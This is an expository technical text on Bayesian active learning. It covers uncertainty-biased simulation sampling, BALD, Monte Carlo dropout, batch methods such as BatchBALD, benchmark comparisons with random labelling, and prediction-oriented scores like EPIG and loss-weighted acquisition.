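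FLARE's training runs raised the temperature, which makes rare events more common but also changes which structures appear. A more direct method is to alter the forces so that the simulation moves towards structures the model is uncertain about. Kulichenko and colleagues added an artificial energy term, computed from ensemble disagreement, that pushes atoms into arrangements on which the networks differ. In half a nanosecond at 350 K, the small molecule acetylacetone underwent 90 proton transfers with this term and none without it. Heating to 620 K instead produced only 48. Zaverkin and colleagues used a similar bias with an uncertainty estimate that needs no ensemble. For another small molecule, training on the resulting data gave an energy error 13 times lower than training on data from ordinary simulation at 300 K.

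Biasing a simulation towards uncertainty can also fill the training set with distorted structures that would never occur in practice. Kang and colleagues countered this by penalising structures with implausibly high predicted energy. They then used about 300 additional DFT calculations to correct the faults they had found. The bias also does not steer the simulation towards regions where all the networks make the same mistake.

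Some methods explore without relying on the uncertainty estimate. Metadynamics adds energy to places the simulation has already been, which drives it elsewhere, but the user must usually choose in advance which motions to track. Nested sampling explores structures across a wide range of energies instead of following one trajectory. Unglert and colleagues used it to select silicon structures for DFT. Starting from 480 structures, they matched the accuracy of a hand-built database of 2,475.

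## Choosing images to label by disagreement between models

A learner with access to a hospital's archive of unlabelled scans can rank all the images and send the highest-ranked ones to a specialist. It doesn't need a threshold, unlike a learner in an atomic simulation, which sees structures one at a time. The Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) score, which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, ranks images by how much each label should reveal about the model's parameters.

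### From parameters to labels

The score starts as the expected drop in the entropy of the parameters $\theta$ when the learner obtains the label $y$ of an input $x$. Writing both entropies as averages of logarithms turns the drop into the average logarithm of a ratio:

$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid D, x, y] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid D, x, y)}{p(\theta \mid D)}\right].$$

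By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $p(y \mid x, \theta)\,/\,p(y \mid x, D)$, which contains only probabilities of labels. Substituting it and splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = \underbrace{H[y \mid x, D]}_{\text{entropy of the average prediction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{average entropy of each model's prediction}}.$$

The second form needs only the current posterior. For a pool of 10,000 images in ten classes, the first would need 100,000 hypothetical posteriors, one for each possible label of each image. The first form also fails for a Gaussian process, because a function has infinitely many parameters and their entropy is poorly defined.

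Houlsby and colleagues applied the second form to a Gaussian process classifier, in which a hidden function $f$ gives the probability of "yes" as $\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the posterior for $f(x)$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score in bits is approximately

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right),$$

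where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no label with probability $p$ and $C = \sqrt{\pi \ln 2 / 2} \approx 1.04$. On the boundary between the classes $\mu$ is zero and the first term, the total entropy, is always 1 bit. The full score is zero there if the learner knows the function exactly, 0.28 bits if $\sigma = 1$ and 0.67 bits if $\sigma = 3$.

The formula itself introduces very little error. With a posterior obtained by slow sampling, the query it selected on a cancer dataset carried only 0.16% less information than the best available one. Fitting a Gaussian posterior with expectation propagation, a standard approximation, raised this shortfall to about 7.5%, and the cruder Laplace approximation raised it to about 40%. A good acquisition function can therefore still choose poor queries if the posterior is inaccurate.

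In tests on small classification problems, BALD needed fewer labels on average than random selection and seven other methods. The next-best method needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD, even though it used much more computation and had access to the test inputs. Selection by total entropy did about as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Total entropy did badly on artificial data with a block of noisy points on the class boundary.

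### Dropout as a supply of models

Image classifiers are neural networks with millions of weights, so training an ensemble of them after every round of labelling is slow. Dropout can produce disagreement with less computation. At each training step, it sets a random selection of a layer's units to zero, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Users normally switch dropout off to make predictions.

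In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, because it fits a simple distribution over the weights to the true posterior. In this distribution, each weight is close to zero if dropout has removed its unit and close to its learned value otherwise. If dropout stays on at prediction time, each pass through the network drops a new random set of units, so it acts as a draw from the fitted distribution. The learner runs an image through the network perhaps 20 or 100 times and applies the ensemble formula to the predictions.

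This procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, requires only one trained network. But its samples are all copies of that network with some units dropped, so they share its learned weights and may agree where independently trained networks would not.

### Handwritten digits and skin lesions

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) combined dropout with BALD and tested the combination on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They began with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and used another 100 to tune the training. In each of 100 rounds, the learner scored the images in the pool, requested labels for the ten highest-scoring ones and retrained the network from scratch. The table gives the number of labels at which the error on 10,000 test images fell to 10% and to 5%, averaged over three repetitions.

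| Selection rule | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Total entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 40% as many labels as random selection to reach 5% error. The variation ratio, which is one minus the probability of the most likely class, needed even fewer, although it measures total uncertainty. Most handwritten digits are unambiguous, so there was little noise for BALD to avoid. The advantage over random selection depended on the sampled models. With dropout switched off at prediction time, the same network learned more slowly and ended less accurate. The BALD score is then zero for every image, because a single model leaves no disagreement to measure.

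The second test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. After setting aside a balanced test set of 200 and a starting set of 100, Gal and colleagues had a pool of 600 images, only 53 of them malignant. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs, adapted it to the lesions, and acquired 100 labels at a time. BALD found malignant lesions faster than random selection and separated them from benign ones more accurately at the same number of labels. After four rounds, the network trained on BALD's selections even outperformed one trained on the entire pool, possibly because BALD had skipped near-identical images with contradictory labels. However, results differed greatly between the two random divisions of the data, and the test set was small.

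Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a neural network could produce a usable BALD score, but their tasks were much easier than the ones later studies used to compare BALD with random labelling.

### Redundancy in a batch

Gal and colleagues requested labels in batches because retraining after every label would take too long. Each skin-lesion experiment took 20 hours even with batches of 100. Specialists also prefer to label many images in one sitting. The simplest way to build a batch of $b$ images is to take the $b$ images with the highest scores, but each score is calculated as if its image were the only one to be labeled before retraining.

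In the earlier example, one of two equally likely models predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, so one label gives 0.531 bits of information about which model is right. If the pool contains two copies of that input, each has this score, and the scores add up to 1.062 bits. The two labels can't provide that much information, because identifying the right model out of two takes only 1 bit. The labels agree with probability 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18, so their joint entropy is 1.680 bits. Subtracting 0.469 bits of noise for each label leaves 0.742 bits, so the second copy adds only 0.211 bits.

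Pairing the first image with a lower-scoring one can give more information than pairing it with its copy. Suppose the models also disagree about a second, unrelated feature, and predict 0.8 and 0.2 for a third image that tests it. That image's label alone gives only 0.278 bits, but this information does not overlap with the first image's. Together the two labels give 0.809 bits, more than the two copies give, although selecting the two highest-scoring images would still choose the copies.

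### Scoring the batch as a whole

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of separate scores with the information that all the labels in the batch would provide together:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b; \theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, D) = H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, D] - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y_i \mid x_i, \theta].$$

The second term is still a sum over images, because their labels are independent once the parameters are known. The first term accounts for the overlap. The labels of two copies of an image are strongly correlated, so their joint entropy is smaller than the sum of their separate entropies.

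A large pool contains too many possible batches to check them all, so BatchBALD builds the batch greedily. It first selects the image with the highest individual score, then repeatedly adds the image that most increases the batch's joint score until the batch is full. No images are labeled and the network is not retrained while the batch is being built.

Greedy selection works well here because the joint score is submodular, meaning that adding an image to a batch never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller batch contained in the first. The proof uses the independence of the labels given the parameters and the fact that a joint entropy cannot exceed the sum of the individual entropies. The 63% guarantee for greedy measurements of a Gaussian process therefore also holds for the joint information in a batch. The guarantee applies to information about the parameters, as measured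 with the available posterior, and not to accuracy on new images.

Computing the joint entropy takes a lot of computation because ten images of digits have ten billion possible combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues calculated it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. The limit on an ensemble's information gain also applies to the whole batch, and with ten dropout samples it is 3.32 bits. Once the first few images have nearly reached that limit, the scores of the other candidates differ little.

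To test the effect of redundancy, Kirsch and colleagues tripled MNIST by adding two slightly noisy copies of every digit. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores for each batch did worse than choosing at random, but BatchBALD still worked despite the copies. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for the top BALD scores, and did nearly as well as choosing one image at a time. Gal and colleagues had needed 335 labels to reach the same accuracy with BALD, so the network and its training mattered at least as much as how the batch was chosen.

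The results were weaker on harder data. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random selection, but BALD did not, even with batches of five, and it chose too few examples of some classes. On CINIC-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network pretrained on other images needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy under BatchBALD, 12% fewer than the 1,330 it needed under BALD. Kirsch and colleagues warn that both scores do poorly when some classes are much more common than others in the test data, because they select images for learning about all classes.

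Later methods reduced the computation. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) approximates the joint information, which makes larger batches practical. PowerBALD (Kirsch and others) avoids the joint calculation. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each image's BALD score and selects the images with the highest results. In its standard form, this is equivalent to drawing images with probability proportional to their scores, so near-copies of the top image no longer automatically fill the batch.

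### Comparisons with random labelling

Random labelling has proved difficult to beat for deep networks. It needs no uncertainty estimate, and a random batch is roughly as varied as the pool. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) cites four studies of image classification in which no acquisition function reliably beat random labelling once the networks had also learned from unlabelled images. A study of text classification with a pretrained model likewise found no gain. BALD has done better in text overall, with consistent gains in several other studies, but in image classification it sometimes did worse than random labelling and sometimes better.

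In recent comparisons, simple heuristics have also matched or beaten the Bayesian scores. In one experiment in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% with inputs chosen at random, 62.8% with BALD and 63.1% with BatchBALD. Margin sampling, which chooses the inputs with the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely classes, reached 63.4%. BADGE, which looks for uncertain and varied inputs by comparing the changes they would make to the network, reached 64.6%.

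The ranking of selection rules changes with the data. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) compared nine rules by how often each won against the others. Random selection came eighth on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but fifth on PTB-XL, a set of heart recordings, where it beat margin sampling. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) tested seven rules on ten language tasks, with text representations from seven models, and found that no rule was best in every case.

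Some published gains over random labelling may reflect a badly measured baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that results for random labelling differ by up to 13% between studies that used the same dataset and settings. That is far larger than most of the differences between acquisition functions, so beating a single random run is weak evidence that a method helps. Practitioners cannot compare methods on a new task either, because they would have to pay for several sets of labels.

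The largest test in medical imaging is *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025), which involved more than 7,500 training runs on three-dimensional scans of hearts, kidneys, abdominal organs and the hippocampus. The models had to outline structures, and each query was a small block of a scan. BALD, PowerBALD and three other uncertainty scores all beat choosing blocks uniformly at random, but most of a scan is background, so uniform sampling is a weak baseline. *nnActive* also tested a random rule that placed about two thirds of its blocks on or at the edge of a randomly chosen structure, and none of the five scores reliably beat it.

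Redundancy explains part of the result. With the smallest budgets, BALD and total entropy were among the worst methods on three of the four datasets, and the noisy versions of the scores did better. With larger budgets, the order tended to reverse. BALD also selected better blocks when the networks used for selection were trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 200. Final models trained on the better blocks scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct outline, although all final models had the same training time.

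In *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, the same group (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) reported a method that beats the stronger random rule. It divides two thirds of each batch equally among the structures that the network predicts, and uses the rest for the most uncertain blocks regardless of structure. It adds heavy noise to the scores in early rounds and reduces it later. Across 24 combinations of dataset, budget and block size, its final overlap averaged 72.8 points, compared with 67.9 for PowerBALD and 65.4 for BALD. It was the only active method that averaged higher than the stronger random rules.

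The new method lost about a fifth of its comparisons with the strongest random rule, almost all on scans with 15 organs and the smallest budget. On four further datasets that were not used to design it, neither random rule beat it significantly. It scores images by total entropy, so its improvement over BALD comes from balance and variety within the batch and does not depend on separating epistemic uncertainty from noise.

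### A pretrained encoder with a small Bayesian head

Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute much of BALD's poor record to the networks used to compute its score. A network trained on only a handful of labels has not learned which images resemble one another, though it could have learned this from the unlabelled pool. BALD therefore uses some labels to reduce epistemic uncertainty that could have been reduced without them.

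The score also assumes that the learner will update its posterior exactly by Bayes' rule, which a large network does not do. Bickford Smith and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by comparing networks trained on 10 labels with networks trained on 10,000. With dropout, ensembles and a variational method, much of the uncertainty attributed to noise at 10 labels had disappeared at 10,000. That uncertainty was therefore epistemic, and a score that subtracts it as noise will rank the images wrongly.

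Their remedy is to split the network in two. An encoder learns from the unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers, and then stays fixed. A small classifier on top of it, the head, has a posterior over its parameters and learns from the labels. Updating the head is fast and closer to exact Bayesian inference. The encoder processes each image only once, so on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a round of active learning took 29 seconds instead of more than 42 minutes. For digits, where the original network was already small, the time fell only from 32 seconds to 17.

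The split improved accuracy under every selection rule, but it did not make BALD reliable. On digits, BALD clearly beat random labelling in only two of four combinations of encoder and head. EPIG, a score that counts only information about predictions on inputs of interest, gave more consistent gains. Both scores had a particularly large advantage over random labelling when the pool contained many images from irrelevant classes. Standard benchmarks use cleaned pools in which almost every image is relevant, so they make random labelling look better than it would on the messy archives a real project might have.

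### Sampling the labels of a partial batch

A small head also makes another solution to the batch problem affordable. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, imitate one-at-a-time selection by inventing provisional labels while they build the batch. Their method, in a version revised in 2026, works as follows:

1. Draw ten sets of labels for the whole pool from the current posterior. Each set is a plausible guess at all the answers, with consistent labels for similar images.
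2. Make ten copies of the model, one for each set, and choose the input with the highest score averaged over the copies.
3. Update each copy as if its own provisional label for that input were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full, then discard the provisional labels and request the real ones.

After the third step, labeling a near-copy of the chosen input would give the models little new information, so its score falls. BatchBALD has a similar effect, but it computes probabilities for whole combinations of labels, and the number of posterior samples this requires grows exponentially with the batch size. Partial batch label sampling uses joint probabilities of at most two labels, but it has to update ten models after every choice, which is practical for a linear classifier on fixed features but not for a full network.

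Hu and Mussmann tested it with EPIG as the score on 11 image, text and tabular datasets, with three labelling budgets and ten repetitions. The table shows how often each Bayesian method was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best, and how often it lost to the method that beat it most often.

| Method | Best or tied | Losses to its worst rival |
|---|---|---|
| Top BALD scores | 33.3% | 74.4% |
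| PowerBALD | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| BatchBALD (batches of 10 only) | 51.2% | 65.3% |
| Top EPIG scores | 68.3% | 47.1% |
| EPIG with partial batch label sampling | 99.7% | 1.4% |

BatchBALD appears only for batches of ten because, with batches of 20, it had not finished one round in the time the new method took to finish all ten rounds. Switching the score from BALD to EPIG helped considerably even without protection against redundancy, and the provisional labels removed most of the remaining losses. In a separate comparison, batches of 20 chosen with provisional labels mostly matched the accuracy of choosing the same number of inputs one at a time.

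The new method's lead over non-Bayesian heuristics was smaller. It was best or tied in 87.6% of those comparisons, compared with 72.7% for GALAXY, a heuristic designed for classes of unequal size, 71.4% for choosing the inputs with the least confident predictions, and 36.1% for random labelling. Most of the tasks had only two classes, because the computation EPIG needs grows with the square of the number of classes. Hu and Mussmann turned each image and text task into a search for one class among all the others. Choosing carefully what to label should help most when a class is rare, as it is in these searches.

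A learner that asks one question at a time avoids the batch problem. *BALD-SAM* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) uses BALD to decide where in an image to place the next click for the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained network that outlines an object from a few marked points. The method keeps the network fixed and adds a small head with a Bayesian last layer. It scores candidate locations within one image and recomputes the scores after every click. On a benchmark of clicks recorded from people, its sequence of outlines improved on the human ones in 8 of 14 categories. On five medical datasets, it gave the most accurate final outlines of the automatic methods tested. Its advantage varied between three generations of the underlying network and was largest where the fixed model still had substantial epistemic uncertainty.

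## Choosing labels that improve the predictions that matter

BALD rates a label by how much we expect it to reveal about a model's parameters. People who pay for labels usually want something narrower, such as accurate diagnoses for one hospital's patients. A label can reveal a lot about the parameters but barely reduce the uncertainty in those diagnoses. Several acquisition functions therefore measure the expected improvement in the predictions themselves, or the expected reduction in the user's loss from wrong predictions.

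### Information in the wrong place

Suppose a learner models a function with a Gaussian process that has prior variance 1, a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1 and noise variance 0.1. The learner has one observation, at 0, and the goal is to predict the function accurately at 1. It can gather one more label, either at 1 or at 3.

The formula for information gain shows that a label at 3 gives 1.20 nats of information about the function and a label at 1 gives 1.02. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) A learner that maximises information about the function therefore chooses the label at 3.

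What the label does for the prediction at 1 depends on the posterior covariance, which measures how strongly the learner's uncertainty at two inputs is linked:

$$c(x, x') = k(x, x') - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x').$$

A label at $x_+$ lowers the variance at $x$ from $\sigma^2(x)$ to

$$\sigma^2(x) - \frac{c(x, x_+)^2}{\sigma^2(x_+) + \sigma_n^2}.$$

The covariance between 1 and 3 is only 0.129, so the label at 3 lowers the variance at 1 from 0.666 to 0.650, while the label at 1 lowers it to 0.087. If the learner could query anywhere, the best place would be just past the target, at about 1.07, because the observation at 0 already provides information from the other side.

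*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar example to its limit. Predictions matter only between 0 and 1, the noise variance is 1, and the learner makes $M$ observations at $M$, $2M$ and so on up to $M^2$. When $M$ is large, the observations are too far apart for their information to overlap, so each adds half a bit. As $M$ grows, the total information grows without bound, but the information about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero.

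Linear models mostly avoid this problem because their parameters and predictions are tightly coupled. The coupling is looser in neural networks, which can have many redundant parameters, and in Gaussian processes, which in effect have infinitely many parameters.

### Expected predictive information gain

The remedy that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose is to change the quantity the learner wants information about. Let $p_*(x_*)$ be the distribution of the inputs on which the user will need predictions, and let $y_*$ be the unknown label of one such target input. The expected predictive information gain (EPIG) of a candidate $x$ is the average drop in the entropy of $y_*$ when the learner obtains the candidate's label $y$:

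$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[y_* \mid x_*, D] - H[y_* \mid x_*, D, x, y]\big].$$

Writing the entropies as averages of logarithms turns the drop into the logarithm of $p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\,/\,p(y_* \mid x_*)$, leaving $D$ out of the notation. Multiplying the top and bottom of this ratio by $p(y \mid x)$ gives

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y_*}\left[\log \frac{p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*)}{p(y \mid x)\,p(y_* \mid x_*)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big].$$

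The score is the mutual information between the candidate's label and the label of a random target. It is zero if the two labels are independent under the learner's current beliefs, no matter how uncertain the learner is about each label.

For a Gaussian process, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two noisy labels. In the example with a single target at 1, this gives:

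| Label at | Information about the function (nats) | Variance left at 1 | Information about a label at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.087 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.404 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.650 | 0.01 |

For class labels, the learner estimates the score from $K$ models drawn from the posterior and $M$ sampled target inputs. Labels are independent once the parameters are known, so the joint probability is an average of products:

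$$p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \theta_i)\,p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta_i).$$

Suppose two equally likely models give a candidate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "yes", so its BALD score is 0.531 bits. If the same models give 0.9 and 0.1 at the target, the two labels agree with probability 0.82 and EPIG is 0.320 bits. If both models give 0.7 at the target, the two labels are independent and EPIG is zero. Estimating EPIG takes on the order of $MK$ operations per candidate, whereas BALD needs only $K$ for class labels.

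*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces this idea to MacKay's 1992 work, which used a fixed set of target inputs and called the quantity the mean marginal information gain. The 2021 paper also examines a joint variant, which counts only the information about the parameters that is relevant to a given set of test inputs.

### Pools full of irrelevant inputs

BALD doesn't account for which inputs are typical, so a larger pool can make it perform worse. Bickford Smith and colleagues showed this with a Gaussian process classifier on two-dimensional inputs, using pools of 100 to 100,000 points and a budget of 50 labels. All the pools came from the same distribution as the test data, but the larger ones contained more extreme points. BALD chose these points, so its accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 points, it did far worse than random labelling over 100 repetitions, while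 EPIG still performed well.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the alternative of discarding irrelevant inputs before running BALD, because a learner often cannot tell at the outset which inputs are irrelevant. An input that is rare among the targets may still share the features that decide their labels, and the probability density of an image is a poor guide to whether it is unusual.

They also compared the scores on three versions of the MNIST digits, repeating each experiment 20 times with a budget of 300 labels. In the first version, all ten digits were equally common. In the second, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as 0 to 4, though the test data were balanced. In the third, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool held 4,000 images of every digit, so four fifths of it was irrelevant. If the learner requested a label for one of the other digits, it received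 the label "neither".

EPIG outperformed BALD and random labelling on all three, by the widest margin in the cluttered pool. It also beat total entropy and BADGE. On three smaller problems with telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. Those tests used random forests as well as dropout networks, treating each decision tree as one draw from the posterior.

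In these runs the learner had a sample of unlabelled inputs that matched the test data. Bickford Smith and colleagues repeated the digit experiments with less information. In one variant the learner knew only how common each class would be among the targets, and drew target inputs from the pool with weights

$$w(x) = \sum_{y} \frac{p_*(y)\,p(y \mid x)}{\bar{p}(y)},$$

where $\bar{p}(y)$ is the average predicted probability of class $y$ across the pool. If half the targets are 1s and the model expects a tenth of the pool to be 1s, an image that is certainly a 1 has weight 5 and an image that is certainly a 3 has weight 0. In the other variant the learner simply drew its targets from the pool. EPIG kept its strong performance in both. That is a little surprising for the cluttered pool, where most such targets are irrelevant. One possible reason is that eight of the digits shared the label "neither",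 which left less to learn about them.

### Retraining on every possible answer

A more direct way to improve predictions is expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001. For each candidate and each label it might have, the learner retrains the model as if that label were correct and estimates the new model's expected loss on the rest of the pool. It then averages these losses over the candidate's possible labels, weighted by their current probabilities, and requests the label of the candidate with the lowest average.

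The method works with any classification loss, but so much retraining is impractical for most models. According to Huang and colleagues, Roy and McCallum kept the retraining feasible by using models with fast incremental updates and further approximations.

EPIG is closely related. The entropy of $y_*$ before the query is the same for every candidate, so maximising EPIG minimises the expected log loss on target inputs after the update, if the model's beliefs are right. EPIG replaces the retrained model with an exact Bayesian update, which lets the learner compute the score from current predictions alone.

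With some recent models, the hypothetical retraining takes very little compute. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the remaining labels without changing its weights, so simulating one more label only requires adding one row to the input. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) uses this to compute EPIG with no posterior over parameters. In each round, the method tries every possible label for up to 64 shortlisted rows and measures the effect on the predictions for up to 256 target rows.

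Frey compared EPIG with nine other rules on 20 datasets, mostly with a budget of 100 labels, and measured performance by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. EPIG's final kappa averaged 0.578, compared with 0.563 for margin sampling and 0.536 for random labelling. It beat random labelling on 16 of the datasets. The labels EPIG chose were also useful to other models. XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, reached 0.530 with them and 0.498 with labels chosen using its own margins.

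For the first 40 labels, the best rule was one that spreads its choices across the more uncertain half of the pool. EPIG overtook it only at about 60 labels. On the eight largest datasets, with 1% of the pool labelled, that rule achieved 60.4% of the kappa available from the full pool, compared with 50.9% for EPIG. With 10% labelled, EPIG was ahead, at 87.0% compared with 82.0%. Frey's explanation is that a model with very few labels makes uninformative predictions about the targets, so a score computed from those predictions is unreliable.

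A much simpler rule did almost as well as EPIG. It finds the target inputs the model is least certain about and labels the pool row nearest to each. Its final kappa was 0.008 lower than EPIG's, a difference that could be due to chance, and on the large datasets a run took 18 seconds instead of 145. In these tests, EPIG's information calculation therefore added little to the benefit of knowing where predictions would be needed.

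### Starting from the loss

EPIG measures success by log loss, which penalizes giving the true label a low probability, but users may care about other errors. A protein designer may need accuracy mainly for the proteins that bind best, and an engineer may find an optimistic forecast much more dangerous than a pessimistic one. Huang and colleagues derive an acquisition function from whatever loss the user specifies.

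Let $z$ be the unknown quantity, $a$ the forecast or action that the user will eventually choose, and $\ell(z, a)$ the resulting loss. If the user chooses well, the expected loss under beliefs $p(z)$ is

$$h_\ell[p(z)] = \min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\ell(z, a)].$$

This number measures uncertainty in units of the user's own loss. The value of a query is the amount by which it should fall:

$$h_\ell[p(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[h_\ell[p(z \mid x, y)]\big].$$

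The difficulty is the minimisation, which the learner would have to repeat for every candidate and every possible label. Huang and colleagues remove it for losses of the form $w(z)\,D_\phi(T(z), a)$. Here $w$ is a weight that states how much errors matter when the true value is $z$, $T$ is a transformation of $z$, and $D_\phi$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance built from a convex function $\phi$:

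$$D_\phi(u, v) = \phi(u) - \phi(v) - \langle \nabla\phi(v),\, u - v \rangle.$$

For any such loss, the best action is the average of $T(z)$ under beliefs reweighted by $w$. At that action the last term averages to zero, which leaves

$$h = \bar{w}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_w[\phi(T(z))] - \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_w[T(z)]\big)\Big),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the reweighted average. With equal weights, $T(z) = z$ and $\phi(u) = u^2$, the loss is squared error and $h$ is the variance. With class labels coded as lists of zeros and a single one, and $\phi(u) = \sum_i u_i \log u_i$, the loss is log loss and $h$ is the entropy. Scores that researchers had derived separately then follow from two choices:

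| Unknown quantity | Loss | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical prediction at a random target input | Squared error | Expected variance reduction, a Bayesian form of the rule of Cohn and colleagues |
| Model parameters | Log loss | BALD |
| Label of a random target input | Log loss | EPIG |

The result does not cover some losses, such as absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median instead of an average.

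With the unequal weights $w(z) = e^{z}$ and a Gaussian forecast of mean $m$ and variance $v$, the uncertainty becomes $v\,e^{m + v/2}$. An input with a predicted value of 3 then scores about 20 times as high as one with the same variance and a predicted value of 0. Huang and colleagues tested this weighting on a curve with two high peaks, starting from 3 observations and adding 25. The table gives average test losses over 25 runs.

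| Selection rule | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

Each score was best on the loss it was built for. Weighted selection was worse than random labelling on ordinary squared error because it concentrated its labels where the curve was high. A user who specifies the wrong loss can therefore get worse predictions than random labelling would give.

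The same pattern held on three real regression datasets, which covered concrete, yachts and house prices. On house prices, Huang and colleagues also tried the Linex loss, which penalizes large overestimates much more heavily than underestimates. The matched and unmatched scores often differed by a factor of ten. In three classification tasks, they weighted errors on two classes 50 times as heavily as errors on the rest. The weighted form of EPIG selected more examples from those two classes and lowered the weighted loss.

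Huang and colleagues point out that putting the weights into the model's training, instead of the acquisition function, would distort the model's predictions of each candidate's label, which the score relies on.

### Labels for a decision

Sometimes the user needs only a good choice among a few options, not a forecast. In the earlier example, a machine's settings P, Q and R had estimated yields of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose the learner can test one setting, almost without error, before the factory commits to one. Without a test, the factory would choose P. The value of a test is how much it is expected to increase the yield of the setting the factory chooses.

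Testing R gives the most information about the yields but raises the expected yield by only 0.0025, because R would have to be two standard deviations better than expected to replace P as the best option. Testing Q raises it by 0.0167. Testing P raises it by almost nothing, because no plausible result would change the decision. The loss is not a Bregman divergence, but the learner can find the minimum by checking each of the three options.

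The learner could instead seek information about which option is best, as an agent in a control task can seek information about the optimal trajectory, but this ignores how much better the best option is. If two settings had equal estimated yields, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the learner would have one bit of uncertainty about which was better, yet testing one of them would add only 0.004 to the expected yield.

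In medicine, the relevant quantity is often the effect of a treatment on a particular kind of patient. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) develops prediction-oriented selection for this problem. Each query pairs a person with a treatment. Ordinary EPIG would measure how much the outcome for one pair reveals about the outcomes for others. But a learner could predict most outcomes well and still know little about the difference that treatment makes, which is a reason to target the effect directly.

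### Where prediction-oriented selection can fail

All these scores require a description of the target inputs. Frey's method assumes that the learner has the target inputs, or a representative sample of them, before labelling begins. Part of its lead over ordinary rules comes from this extra knowledge. A control that ignored uncertainty and labelled the nearest rows to randomly chosen targets had better average performance over the whole run than random labelling on 13 of the 20 datasets. But with a second foundation model, the same control was no better than random. If users' needs change after the labels arrive, a learner that ignored the rest of the input space may have to start again. Broader exploration reduces this risk.

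The scores also depend on the model's joint predictions, which describe how one label bears on another. In the one-dimensional example, a learner that wrongly took the length scale to be 3 would calculate that a label at 3 cuts the variance at 1 by about 55%, from 0.187 to 0.085. With the correct length scale, the reduction is about 2%. A model can give accurate probabilities for single inputs and still be wrong about how their labels are related. In later work on pretrained encoders, Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute part of EPIG's success to how well the encoder captures which images are similar.

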